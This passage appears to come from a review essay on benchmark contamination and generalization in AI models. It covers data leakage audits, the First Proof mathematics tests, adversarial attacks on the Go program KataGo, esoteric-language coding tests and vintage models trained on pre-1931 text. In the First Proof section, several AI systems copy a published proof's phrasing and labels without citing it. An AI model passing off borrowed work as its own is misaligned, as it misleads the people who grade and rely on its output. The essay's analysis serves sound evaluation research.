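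To find these pairs, they converted the texts into lists of numbers that represent meaning, picked out the training examples closest to each test question, and had a language model judge whether they matched. They searched all of the data from the later phases of training and 1% of the pretraining data. Every MBPP question had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the questions from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. They then applied the published filters of several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs.

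The 100% figure for MBPP is less alarming than it seems, because every programming course covers nested lists, and a model that learned to flatten them from many examples has arguably just learned some Python. So it matters whether the benefit extends beyond the benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by the same amount on the half it had not trained on. Training on similar texts that were not duplicates made almost no difference. When they mixed in duplicates at the rate they estimated for real training data, about 4 in 10,000, accuracy on that second half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

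Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not rise, so Spiesberger and colleagues call the effect "shallow generalization". This evidence is weaker than the gain on the untouched half. On the detective puzzles used as the comparison for MuSR, Olmo 3 scored 28% and guessing gives about 24%, so the puzzles may have been too hard to show a modest improvement. The gain on the untouched half means that holding back some of a benchmark's questions doesn't protect them if the rest leak.

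### An audit of six models

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for contamination in MMLU, whose multiple-choice questions cover 57 subjects. They first searched the web for nine questions from each subject, 513 in all. They counted a question as contaminated if the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word runs. They found that 13.8% were contaminated. The rate for philosophy was 66.7%, but that is six of only nine questions. Finding a question on the web also doesn't show that a model trained on it.

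The second experiment used GPT-4o to rewrite 100 other questions in two ways. A paraphrase changed the wording, and an indirect version also replaced names with descriptions. The third experiment went back to the 513 questions. Each model had to restore either one hidden wrong answer option or one hidden long word from the question.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, paraphrased | Accuracy, indirect | Wrong option restored exactly | Missing word restored exactly |
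|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% | 15.6% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% | 15.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% | 19.9% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% | 13.1% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% | 21.4% | 57.8% |
| **Average** | **61.5%** | **56.4%** | **54.5%** | **14.2%** | **47.4%** |

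The average drop of 7 points on indirect questions suggests that familiar wording helped. However, indirect questions may also be harder, and GPT-4o, which wrote them, was the only model that didn't lose accuracy on them. Reddy M and Karmakar also report that 72.5% of questions set off "memorization signals", meaning that a model restored the missing word or at least half of the missing option. That figure probably greatly overstates memorization. Language models are trained to predict words from context, and a model given the options "I only", "II only" and "both I and II" can work out that the fourth is "neither". Exact recall of a wrong option is stronger evidence of memorization, and it happened about one time in seven.

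Oddly, DeepSeek-R1 scored barely better than guessing on the original questions and restored nothing exactly. Reddy M and Karmakar think the model had memorized the questions in a "distributed" form, without their exact wording. A fault in how the test collected the model's answers seems more likely to me than it does to them, because of the two columns of zeros.

 A marking fault would also explain why its accuracy was so low.

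### New questions of the same kind

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) gave the best early reply to the charge that models only memorize, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. GSM8k, which OpenAI published in 2021, was then the standard test of school arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from language models. Other people, shown four old problems and one new one, picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. People working under a time limit solved about as many new problems as old ones.

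If a model had only memorized GSM8k, its score would have collapsed on the new problems in GSM1k, but no model's did. The largest drops were about 8%, and almost every version of Phi and Mistral scored lower on GSM1k. The strongest models of the time barely dropped. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for the strong models' results. Either the developers had filtered the data better, or the models had learned to reason well enough that leaked questions no longer mattered. They preferred the second because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and the company was unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one of its models. This is a good argument against pure memorization. But GSM1k's makers matched it to GSM8k as closely as they could, so a model whose training densely covered school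 arithmetic would do equally well on both.

Models that assigned a high probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops in score, as they would if they had memorized it. But Math-Shepherd, which had one of the largest drops, assigned that text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with synthetic data about the steps of solutions, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that this gave it information about GSM8k's reasoning even if the questions were never in the data.

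### Generating the tasks and the reasoning

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can make a model's training cover a test. The model generates new tasks of the same type as the test and tries to solve them, writing out its reasoning. A program checks the solutions. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones and repeats the process with the improved model. Nobody has to write a task or mark an answer, so the loop can produce millions of examples.

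Training on the reasoning prepares a model for more puzzles than training on the answers, because reasoning contains steps that, unlike an answer, work for many puzzles of the same type, such as listing the objects in a grid and checking each for symmetry. Spiesberger and colleagues saw this on a small scale in their experiment, where Claude Opus 4.5 had written the worked solutions for Olmo 3's training, and Olmo 3 gained more when a better model wrote them.

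An invented example shows why secrecy is no defence against the loop. Suppose that every puzzle of some type combines three rules out of a possible hundred. There are 161,700 such combinations. If a developer generates a million puzzles at random, the chance that a particular combination never occurs is

*(1 − 1/161,700)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.2%*

A private puzzle of this type would be new to the model, but the model would almost certainly have trained on the same combination of rules. The private score would measure skill at this type of puzzle rather than the ability to work out an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting, as opposed to task-specific overfitting, where a developer prepares a system for the exact tasks in the test.

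ARC Prize believes that training has come to cover its first two puzzle tests, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzles are coloured grids, which the testers give to models as grids of numbers. The testers did not mention ARC or tell Gemini which number stood for which colour, but it used ARC's colour code in its reasoning, writing "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)".

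This is strong evidence that Gemini had trained on ARC material. It is much weaker evidence of the loop, because the public puzzles use the same code and Gemini could have learned it from ordinary web pages about them. It also doesn't show how much of Gemini's score came from familiarity. Still, the loop would be easy to run. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that leading platforms for testing models, such as Harbor, are also platforms for training them with reinforcement learning.

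### Private, recent and live tests

A private test keeps its questions out of web data, but testers usually have to send them to the developer's servers to get answers. Zhang and colleagues did this with GSM1k. They trusted companies not to train on the questions, but kept a few more problems in reserve in case they did. According to *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a private benchmark of expert-level mathematics, and has access to some of its problems and solutions.

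A private test needs questions of a different kind from the public ones to guard against the generate-and-train loop. ARC Prize took this approach with its third test, which has 25 public tasks and 110 private ones, with deliberately little overlap in how the two sets work. Its earlier puzzle sets had about ten public tasks for every private one. Half of the new test's private tasks go to developers' servers during testing, so some risk of a leak remains.

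Testers can also use questions that people wrote after the model's training cutoff, the last date from which its developers collected web data. Wu and colleagues' results show how well this works against copies. From the first 60% of each problem, the mathematical Qwen model completed 20% of the 2024 AIME exactly and none of the 2025 AIME, which came out after the model. But the 2025 exam was the same sort of exam as its predecessors, and decades of those are online. The protection also expires when the next model comes out with a later cutoff. (Researchers can reverse the method by building a vintage model, which trains only on text from before a chosen historical date.)

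Live benchmarks renew their questions regularly so that the protection lasts. RealMath, which Abouzaid and colleagues describe, turns results from newly posted research papers into questions with short answers. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) introduces OpenConjecture, a collection of unproved conjectures from recent mathematics papers. No one can leak the proof of an open conjecture, but attempts to prove one are harder to mark. Live tests share a weakness with recent exams, because developers can train on old questions if the new ones resemble them.

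### Unpublished research problems

In February 2026 Abouzaid and ten other mathematicians published the first batch of First Proof, ten problems from their own research that they had solved but not yet posted or presented anywhere. Each proof ran to about five pages or less. The group put encrypted solutions online and released the key about a week later. They wanted to test whether models could solve the problems without finding an existing solution, since a model that finds an old proof in an obscure journal can appear to have invented it. They acknowledged that the problems might have leaked, because they had tried them on commercial models beforehand. They had switched off data sharing, but Google still kept such conversations for three days and OpenAI for thirty.

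OpenAI claimed correct solutions to six of the ten. Its staff ran an unreleased model and, for some problems, chose the best of several attempts, as OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) notes that one prompt suggested a specific proof technique, and that GPT-5.2 Pro had apparently solved some of the problems before their release. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but both points bear on how much the model did alone.

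The organizers tightened the rules for the second batch, in June. They ran every system themselves, with no human help, and about thirty experts graded the anonymous solutions. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch* that the four systems together solved seven of ten problems. One solution, in probability theory, took a new approach that impressed the referees. But three systems solved an unpublished geometry problem by adapting a proof of a similar result that the problem's author had published. Some of them borrowed the proof's phrasing line by line, and even its labels, without citing it.

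By the third batch, in October, systems could solve most of the problems. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten by itself, for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness (software that calls models many times and checks their work), solved nine for $1,888. Every problem was solved by at least one system. Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that another harness, MerLean, solved four and Anthropic's Siege solved three. Siege left five problems unanswered because the new scoring penalized wrong answers. Three of the five systems could search the web, where they could have found related proofs but not the solutions.

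These results rule out recall of the answers about as firmly as any test of a commercial model can, but they do not show how close each problem was to published mathematics. For the second batch, the organizers tried to discard candidates that followed quickly from known results, but they missed the geometry problem.

### Whether a describable test can last

In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, the blogger shash42 argues that keeping questions secret or recent is no longer enough. Once developers know what kind of questions a test contains, they can generate or buy training data of that kind and raise their scores. Fixed tests therefore lose their value, and so do live ones unless the kind of question keeps changing in ways that developers can't predict. In shash42's view, models often handle unfamiliar requests that combine familiar elements, but there are far too many possible kinds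 of task for training to target each one.

The generate-and-train loop supports this argument only for some tests. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, it works where the model already has enough knowledge of the field and a program can check answers exactly. It would be much harder to run for a test of whether a model gives a grieving customer good advice. The breadth of the test's description also matters. A few million examples can cover "coloured-grid puzzles with a hidden rule", but "lemmas that research mathematicians need this year" describes a much wider range, and a model trained to handle all of it could do a substantial part of a mathematician's work.

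When a test changes unpredictably, scores from different rounds are no longer comparable. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in June, but the October problems were different and their human proofs could run to twelve pages instead of eight, so the increase doesn't measure progress exactly. Testers can fix this by also giving the new problems to an older model, for as long as its developer keeps it available.

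## Tests that alter a familiar task

A tester who can't see a system's training data can often still guess which parts of a task are familiar and change only those. If the altered task is as hard as the original, a large drop in score suggests that the system depended on the familiar parts. A fast typist, for example, types much more slowly on a keyboard with the letters rearranged, although the keys are no harder to press. Her slower typing doesn't show that she can't spell, and a lower score likewise doesn't show that an AI system lacks related abilities. The method has given its clearest results in the board game Go, where the opponent can change while the rules stay the same.

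### Superhuman Go programs and circular groups

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, has a neural network that proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, and a setting called "visits" fixes how many it examines. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so its training distribution consists mostly of positions from those games.

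Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. They froze KataGo so it couldn't learn from its defeats, and trained the adversary on games against it. The adversary could predict KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network, but otherwise it could only place stones or pass, like any player. It practised first on early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

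The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It left a few stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo, playing without search, passed as if the game were over and lost the points for that territory. Wang and colleagues then blocked KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They repeated the training against the patched KataGo and got a different adversary, which leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

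The new adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. Against the unpatched version with 4,096 visits per move, which is much stronger than the best human players, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on high-end home hardware.

Human amateurs beat this adversary, so it can't have won by playing Go well or simply by setting KataGo harder problems than ordinary opponents do. Kellin Pelrine, one of the paper's authors and a strong amateur player, studied the adversary's games and learned to win the same way without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

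KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. The old adversary soon lost nearly every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended KataGo, and the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the same trick.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developers' own, extra practice with rings, which had more than doubled by then. A new adversary used a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo at 65,536 visits. Another adversary found an unrelated flaw, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This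 adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version, though at only 512 visits.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternately training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In each round, KataGo soon learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time. The last adversary still won 42% of games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits. Another adversary, trained separately with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence did make attacks harder.

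The third defence replaced the neural network. KataGo's network reads the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches, and its developer had suggested that it might have learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which fails when the group is large. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level program with a different design, a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. An adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They now suspect that the weakness comes from self-play training, in which a program only faces an opponent with the same blind spots.

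The differences between the rings are trivial to a human player, and a player who understands why one ring can die will watch for the others. KataGo had to learn each variation from examples, and what it learned transferred poorly to the others. It therefore generalizes less broadly than its record suggests, even within Go.

Two facts weaken the comparison with people. The adversaries searched for KataGo's worst positions, whereas nobody can look for a similar weakness in a human champion by playing thousands of games without the champion learning from them. KataGo is also still far better than any human against ordinary opponents, so these positions would hardly change its average result in normal play.

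### Sums in base 9 and rewritten word problems

Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tried the same idea on language models in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They took tasks that models did well and changed one of the usual assumptions, for example by asking for sums in base 9 instead of base 10. In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and "10" means nine. In 47 + 35, seven plus five is twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so you write 3 and carry 1. Then four plus three plus the carried one is eight, and the answer is 83. A model that carries at ten, as in base 10, will answer 82. The steps are the same in both bases, except that in base 9 you carry at nine.

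A wrong answer could also mean that the model hadn't understood the instruction. Wu's group therefore added simple comprehension checks, such as asking for the number that follows a given number in base 9. GPT-4 and the other 2023 models usually had some success on the altered tasks but did clearly worse than on the originals. The researchers concluded that the models relied partly on procedures tied to the usual conditions.

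In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school word problems from GSM8K into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions, and their scores varied from one set of numbers to another. The researchers also inserted irrelevant remarks, for instance that five of the kiwis someone had picked were rather small. Models often subtracted the five, and scores fell by as much as 65%. These results are harder to interpret than the first, because a pupil may also assume that a teacher had some reason for mentioning the small kiwis.

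These models are now several generations old, so the size of the drops is only of historical interest. A current agent that can run code could also convert the numbers with a line of Python instead of doing base-9 arithmetic by hand. Whether to allow this mattered a great deal in a more recent test.

### Programming in languages that hardly anyone uses

A model that writes good Python may understand programming in general, or it may mainly know Python. Researchers can tell which is true by asking for the same program in an unfamiliar language. An early attempt, *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025), found that models could write some correct code in four obscure languages when given documentation and a few examples, but did far worse than in common languages. In Pyth, which is close to Python, examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%.

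For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short problems at four levels of difficulty, from adding two integers to working out who survives when people standing in a circle drop out at regular intervals. In Python, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80, while Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B each missed one. The models then had to solve the same problems in five "esoteric" languages, which look nothing like Python and which programmers invented as experiments or jokes. Any Python program has an equivalent in each of the five.

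The table shows how many projects on the code-sharing site GitHub carry each language's tag (Python has 684,596), along with two sets of scores for GPT-5.4. The first set shows its best results with ordinary prompting, and the second comes from a later experiment in which it worked as an agent with tools.

| Language | What a program looks like | Tagged projects | GPT-5.4, prompting | GPT-5.4, agent |
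|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | eight symbols that move along a row of memory cells and change them | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | symbols on a grid that the computer reads in any of four directions | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | functions applied to one another, with no variables | 25 | 1.2% | not tested |
| Shakespeare | the dialogue of a play | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

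For the first set, Sharma and Chopra tried five ways of prompting. Every prompt contained the language's documentation, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all six tests. Adding three solved examples raised the average score by just 0.8 percentage points. The most successful method ran the model's program, showed the model the results and allowed it up to five corrections. None of the five models solved any problem above the easiest level.

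The models failed differently in different languages. Their Brainfuck programs usually ran but gave wrong answers. In Whitespace, no model produced a program that ran, because the models kept writing visible characters even when the instructions forbade it.

The *EsoLang-Bench* project page of March 2026 concluded that code generation by AI "relies on training data memorization rather than genuine programming reasoning". By May, Sharma and Chopra's paper described the benchmark more carefully, as a measure of how well models transfer their problem-solving to programming languages outside their training distribution.

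Even this reading assumes that the languages are mainly unfamiliar and not simply hard, but Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that they are hard by design. Adding two integers takes one line of Python. In Brainfuck, the program has to read the digits one at a time, and the programmer has to keep track of every unnamed memory cell. Sharma and Chopra reply that AI systems have solved olympiad mathematics, so difficulty alone can't explain scores near zero. This reply is weak because a proof can be very hard to find without requiring anyone to keep track of hundreds of unnamed cells.

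The scores also don't closely follow the scarcity of the languages. GPT-5.4 did better in Befunge-98 than in Brainfuck, although Befunge-98 has about a twenty-fourth as many tagged projects. Sharma and Chopra group Befunge-98 with the less scarce languages and Whitespace with the scarcest, although by their own count Whitespace has more projects than Befunge-98. They say they can't prove scarcity is the cause without seeing or controlling the training data.

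A few weeks later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested coding agents on the same problems, leaving out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly. The agents could edit files, run programs as often as they liked and reuse code from earlier problems. They had three official attempts at each problem and learned only how many of the six hidden tests each attempt had passed. GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7%.

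Both experiments used GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, so the jump from single digits came from the working conditions, not from more training. The low first scores were therefore weak evidence of whether the model could learn to program in these languages. But tools alone did not ensure a high score. In March, the best score on the project page for any agent with tools was 13.8%, in Brainfuck.

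The strongest agents often used metaprogramming, writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing that code directly. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program directly, and it failed. The agent then wrote a Python generator that produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed every test. In Python, the agent could name each memory cell and reuse working code.

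When the researchers banned such generators, GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score fell from 79 out of 80 problems to 29, and Opus's fell from 64 to 27. JavaScript and Rust worked almost as well as Python for writing the generators.

The agents turned the unfamiliar task back into a familiar one, but an experienced human programmer would probably do the same, and the method was not in the prompt. Finding a way to apply old skills to a new problem is a large part of what people mean by generalization. Even with the ban in place, GPT-5.4 solved 36% of the Brainfuck problems, about six times its best score in the earlier experiment. But the remaining gap to 99% shows how much harder it was for the model to work directly in the language.

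Weaker agents had more trouble finding the method, and the altered test separated agents that had scored about equally on a standard test. The next table compares scores in the esoteric languages with scores on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real repair jobs from popular Python projects.

| Agent's model | SWE-bench Verified | Brainfuck | Average of four esoteric languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
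| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 5.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 6.3% | 32.5% |

The best and worst agents differ by fewer than 7 points on the familiar test and by 88 on the unfamiliar languages. Repairing a large Python project is a different job from writing short programs, so unfamiliarity may not fully explain the contrast. But a company whose software is written in its own private language would learn more from the last column than from the first.

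Sharma and colleagues also investigated what the weaker agents lacked. A written description of the winning strategy made little difference. When they supplied working helper code without solutions, Sonnet's Brainfuck score rose from 12 problems to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini's from 5 to 53, but Haiku's rose only from 4 to 7. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently use the helper code but had trouble writing it themselves.

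### Apple's puzzles and the replies

The best-known dispute about an altered test began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle becomes large enough. The team, again at Apple, varied the size of four puzzles without changing the rules. This departs from the basic method because a larger puzzle also takes more work.

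One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the other *n* − 1 on top of it. If *M(n)* is the number of moves, then

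*M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1*

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 31 moves with five disks, 255 with eight and 1,023 with ten. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. From about seven or eight disks, the reasoning models' accuracy began to drop sharply, and on larger puzzles it fell to zero. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize.

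*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the test had confused reasoning with writing out a very long answer. It asked models for a short Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes). Listing all 32,767 moves would have taken more than 300,000 tokens, at roughly ten per move, and Shojaee and colleagues had allowed 64,000.

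Small errors also add up over a long list. If a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes *m* moves without a mistake with probability *pᵐ*. For ten disks, that gives:

| Accuracy per move | Chance of 1,023 correct moves |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 90% |

A model could therefore have the right procedure and still almost always fail. Real errors aren't independent, so these figures only illustrate why a collapse in the final score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has stopped understanding the task.

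In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the versions the models had to solve were mathematically impossible, so a model's failure on those versions shows nothing about its reasoning.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They defended the main finding with some good evidence. With eight disks, models typically made their first mistake around move 40 of 255, long before they could run out of room for their output. The collapse also persisted when the randomness in DeepSeek-R1's word selection was switched off. Models already failed at River Crossing with three pairs,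 which takes only 11 moves. A model with 95% accuracy per move would complete 11 moves correctly more than half the time, so length doesn't explain those failures well.

Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models the solution method for Hanoi, so that they only had to carry it out, but performance still collapsed at about the same point. The researchers took this as a further sign of weak reasoning. It also supports part of the critics' case, since it suggests that the models struggled to carry out the steps rather than to discover them. Performance also collapsed on a checkers puzzle with much shorter solutions, which is harder to explain by length.

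The Lua result is inconclusive. As Shojaee and colleagues reply, a model may have recalled a program, because programs for these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data. They suspect familiarity also explains why Claude could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Hanoi puzzle but only about four in River Crossing, since large River Crossing puzzles are probably rare on the web. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how often either puzzle occurs in the training data.

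The experiment showed that reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out exact procedures, sometimes even short ones, without tools. It didn't show that their reasoning was an illusion. The test was least fair at the large sizes, where the collapse looked most dramatic.

### Controls for a fair altered test

The River Crossing mistake is the easiest to prevent. Someone should solve every altered task before the test, under the conditions the system will face. Sharma and Chopra did much of this for their languages. One of them solved most of the problems using only the documentation the models received and a program to run the code. But they gave no scores for ordinary programmers, so their results don't show how far a typical Python programmer's score would fall after an afternoon learning Brainfuck.

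A human comparison matters because people also do worse when a task changes. The useful quantity is how much more a system loses than people do:

*excess drop = (system's original score − its altered score) − (people's original score − their altered score)*

Suppose a model's score falls from 98% to 60% when a task is altered, while people's scores fall from 95% to 70%. The model's drop of 38 points is only 13 points larger than the human drop of 25. Subtracting the human drop is crude when scores are near 0% or 100%, but it is better than treating all 38 points as a failure to generalize. People and models should also get comparable instructions and time to practise.

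Shojaee and colleagues report that people scored higher on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, but models scored lower. Leakage of the 2024 questions into training data is therefore a more likely explanation for the models' drop than a harder exam.

Researchers who can train their own models have a stronger option. Sharma and Chopra suggest inventing small programming languages of matched complexity and varying how much of each a model trains on. In the simplest version, a researcher would invent languages A and B, then train one model on A and an otherwise identical model on B. If *A₁* is the first model's score in language A, and so on, the average advantage of familiarity is

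*½ [(A₁ − B₁) + (B₂ − A₂)]*

Suppose the first model scores 90% in A and 50% in B, while the second scores 60% in A and 80% in B. The advantage from familiarity is ½ (40 + 20) = 30 points. B may well be the harder language, since the average score in it is lower, but the difference in difficulty cancels out because each language is familiar to one model and unfamiliar to the other. This test would be expensive for a frontier model, but a small model could show whether a particular alteration measures familiarity at all.

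A tester can check whether the form of the answer affects the result by asking for both a list of moves and a program, leaving enough room for either, and recording where the first mistake occurs. It also helps to report scores with and without tools. An employer mostly wants to know what the whole agent can do, whereas a researcher studying how a model reasons may want to know what it can do unaided. For example, reporting only one of the two sets of scores for GPT-5.4 in the esoteric languages would be misleading.

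A tester needs more than one alteration, including some that the developers haven't seen. Sharma and Chopra planned to add new private problems every six months from November 2026 and to rotate in new languages. The Go experiments show why this is necessary. After practising against one kind of ring, KataGo beat the adversary that had used it, and a tester who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that the weakness was fixed.

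## Tests whose answers cannot be in the training data

A tester who alters a familiar task has to guess which parts the training covered. Two kinds of test avoid this guesswork, at least in principle, because their answers cannot be in the training data. In the first, researchers train a vintage model, whose training text stops at some past date, and ask it about things people worked out later. Many benchmarks already use questions written after a model's training cutoff, but a gap of a century separates a test from the training much more thoroughly than a gap of a few months. In the second, researchers invent a world with its own laws and have an AI system discover them by experiment.

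### Learning Python from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present the largest vintage model they know of, with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens from before 1931, mainly English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and amount of computation, so differences between the two models should come from their training text.

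Nobody had built a digital computer by 1930, so talkie's training text should contain no computer programs. Levine and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, to test whether such a model can learn programming from a few examples. Each prompt contained several randomly chosen Python functions, followed by the beginning of a new one for the model to complete. The model had 100 attempts at each exercise and needed only one correct answer. They ran this test on pairs of vintage and modern models, trained with different amounts of computation. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly and steadily with more training.

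One exercise that talkie solved involves a cipher that replaces each letter with the one five places further on in the alphabet. If *a* is at position 0 and *z* at position 25, the rule is

*new position = (old position + 5) mod 26*

Here "mod 26" means the remainder after dividing by 26, which makes the alphabet start again after *z*. For example, *y* is at position 24, and 24 + 5 = 29 leaves a remainder of 3, so *y* becomes *d*. The prompt contained a working function that encodes text in this way, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the encoding function and changed the plus sign to a minus:

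*old position = (new position − 5) mod 26*

For *d* this gives 3 − 5 = −2, which wraps around the 26-letter alphabet to 24, so the function correctly returns *y*.

Levine and colleagues think the solution suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That is plausible, because ciphers are much older than 1930 and a model could have learned from old books that decoding undoes encoding. But the 100 attempts make the evidence weaker. If a model solves an exercise with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

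*1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰*

This is 63% even when *p* is only 1%. A model that copied the nearest example and changed a symbol more or less at random might also have produced the minus sign. The team agrees that the vintage models still have a long way to go, since all the models' correct solutions were simple one-line programs or small changes to an example in the prompt.

The comparison with the twin also shows how much an ordinary benchmark score depends on what the training data covers. The twin did better than talkie on tests of knowledge, but when Levine and colleagues removed questions about things nobody could have known in 1930, the gap shrank by roughly half. They suspect the rest comes from badly scanned text and the different mix of subjects in old publications. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy.

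### Teaching the 1930 model to repair software

A few Python functions in a prompt give a model very little to learn a field from. In *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm gave talkie much more help by training it further on 100,000 records of AI agents working through software tasks. The model then attempted 446 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified in each of five runs. It solved between 16 and 23 per run, an average of about 4.5%.

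The modern twin averaged 5.75% over three runs after the same additional training. That is about six more jobs per run, only slightly more than the normal variation between runs. So once both models had trained on 100,000 examples, it made little difference whether their original training text came from before or after the invention of the computer. But both scores are so low that a real difference might not have shown up.

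The low scores probably have more to do with the models' modest pretraining than with the age of the text they trained on. Olmedo (2025) reports in *mini-coder* that two smaller modern models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, solved 18.6% and 26.8% of SWE-bench Verified after similar training. The comparison is rough, because those models had four times as many examples and a slightly different set of tasks. But the twin, which also trained on modern text, did much worse than either.

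talkie-1930-coder shows that a model can acquire some skill in a field that was absent from its pretraining. It doesn't show that knowledge from 1930 generalizes to software, because the additional training covered software repair directly. By the time of the test, the jobs were much closer to in-distribution. The test with a few functions in the prompt is better evidence about generalization, and there the vintage models managed only trivial programs. As a measure of skill-acquisition efficiency, the result is poor: after 100,000 worked examples, the model succeeded at about one job in 22.

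### Leaks from later decades

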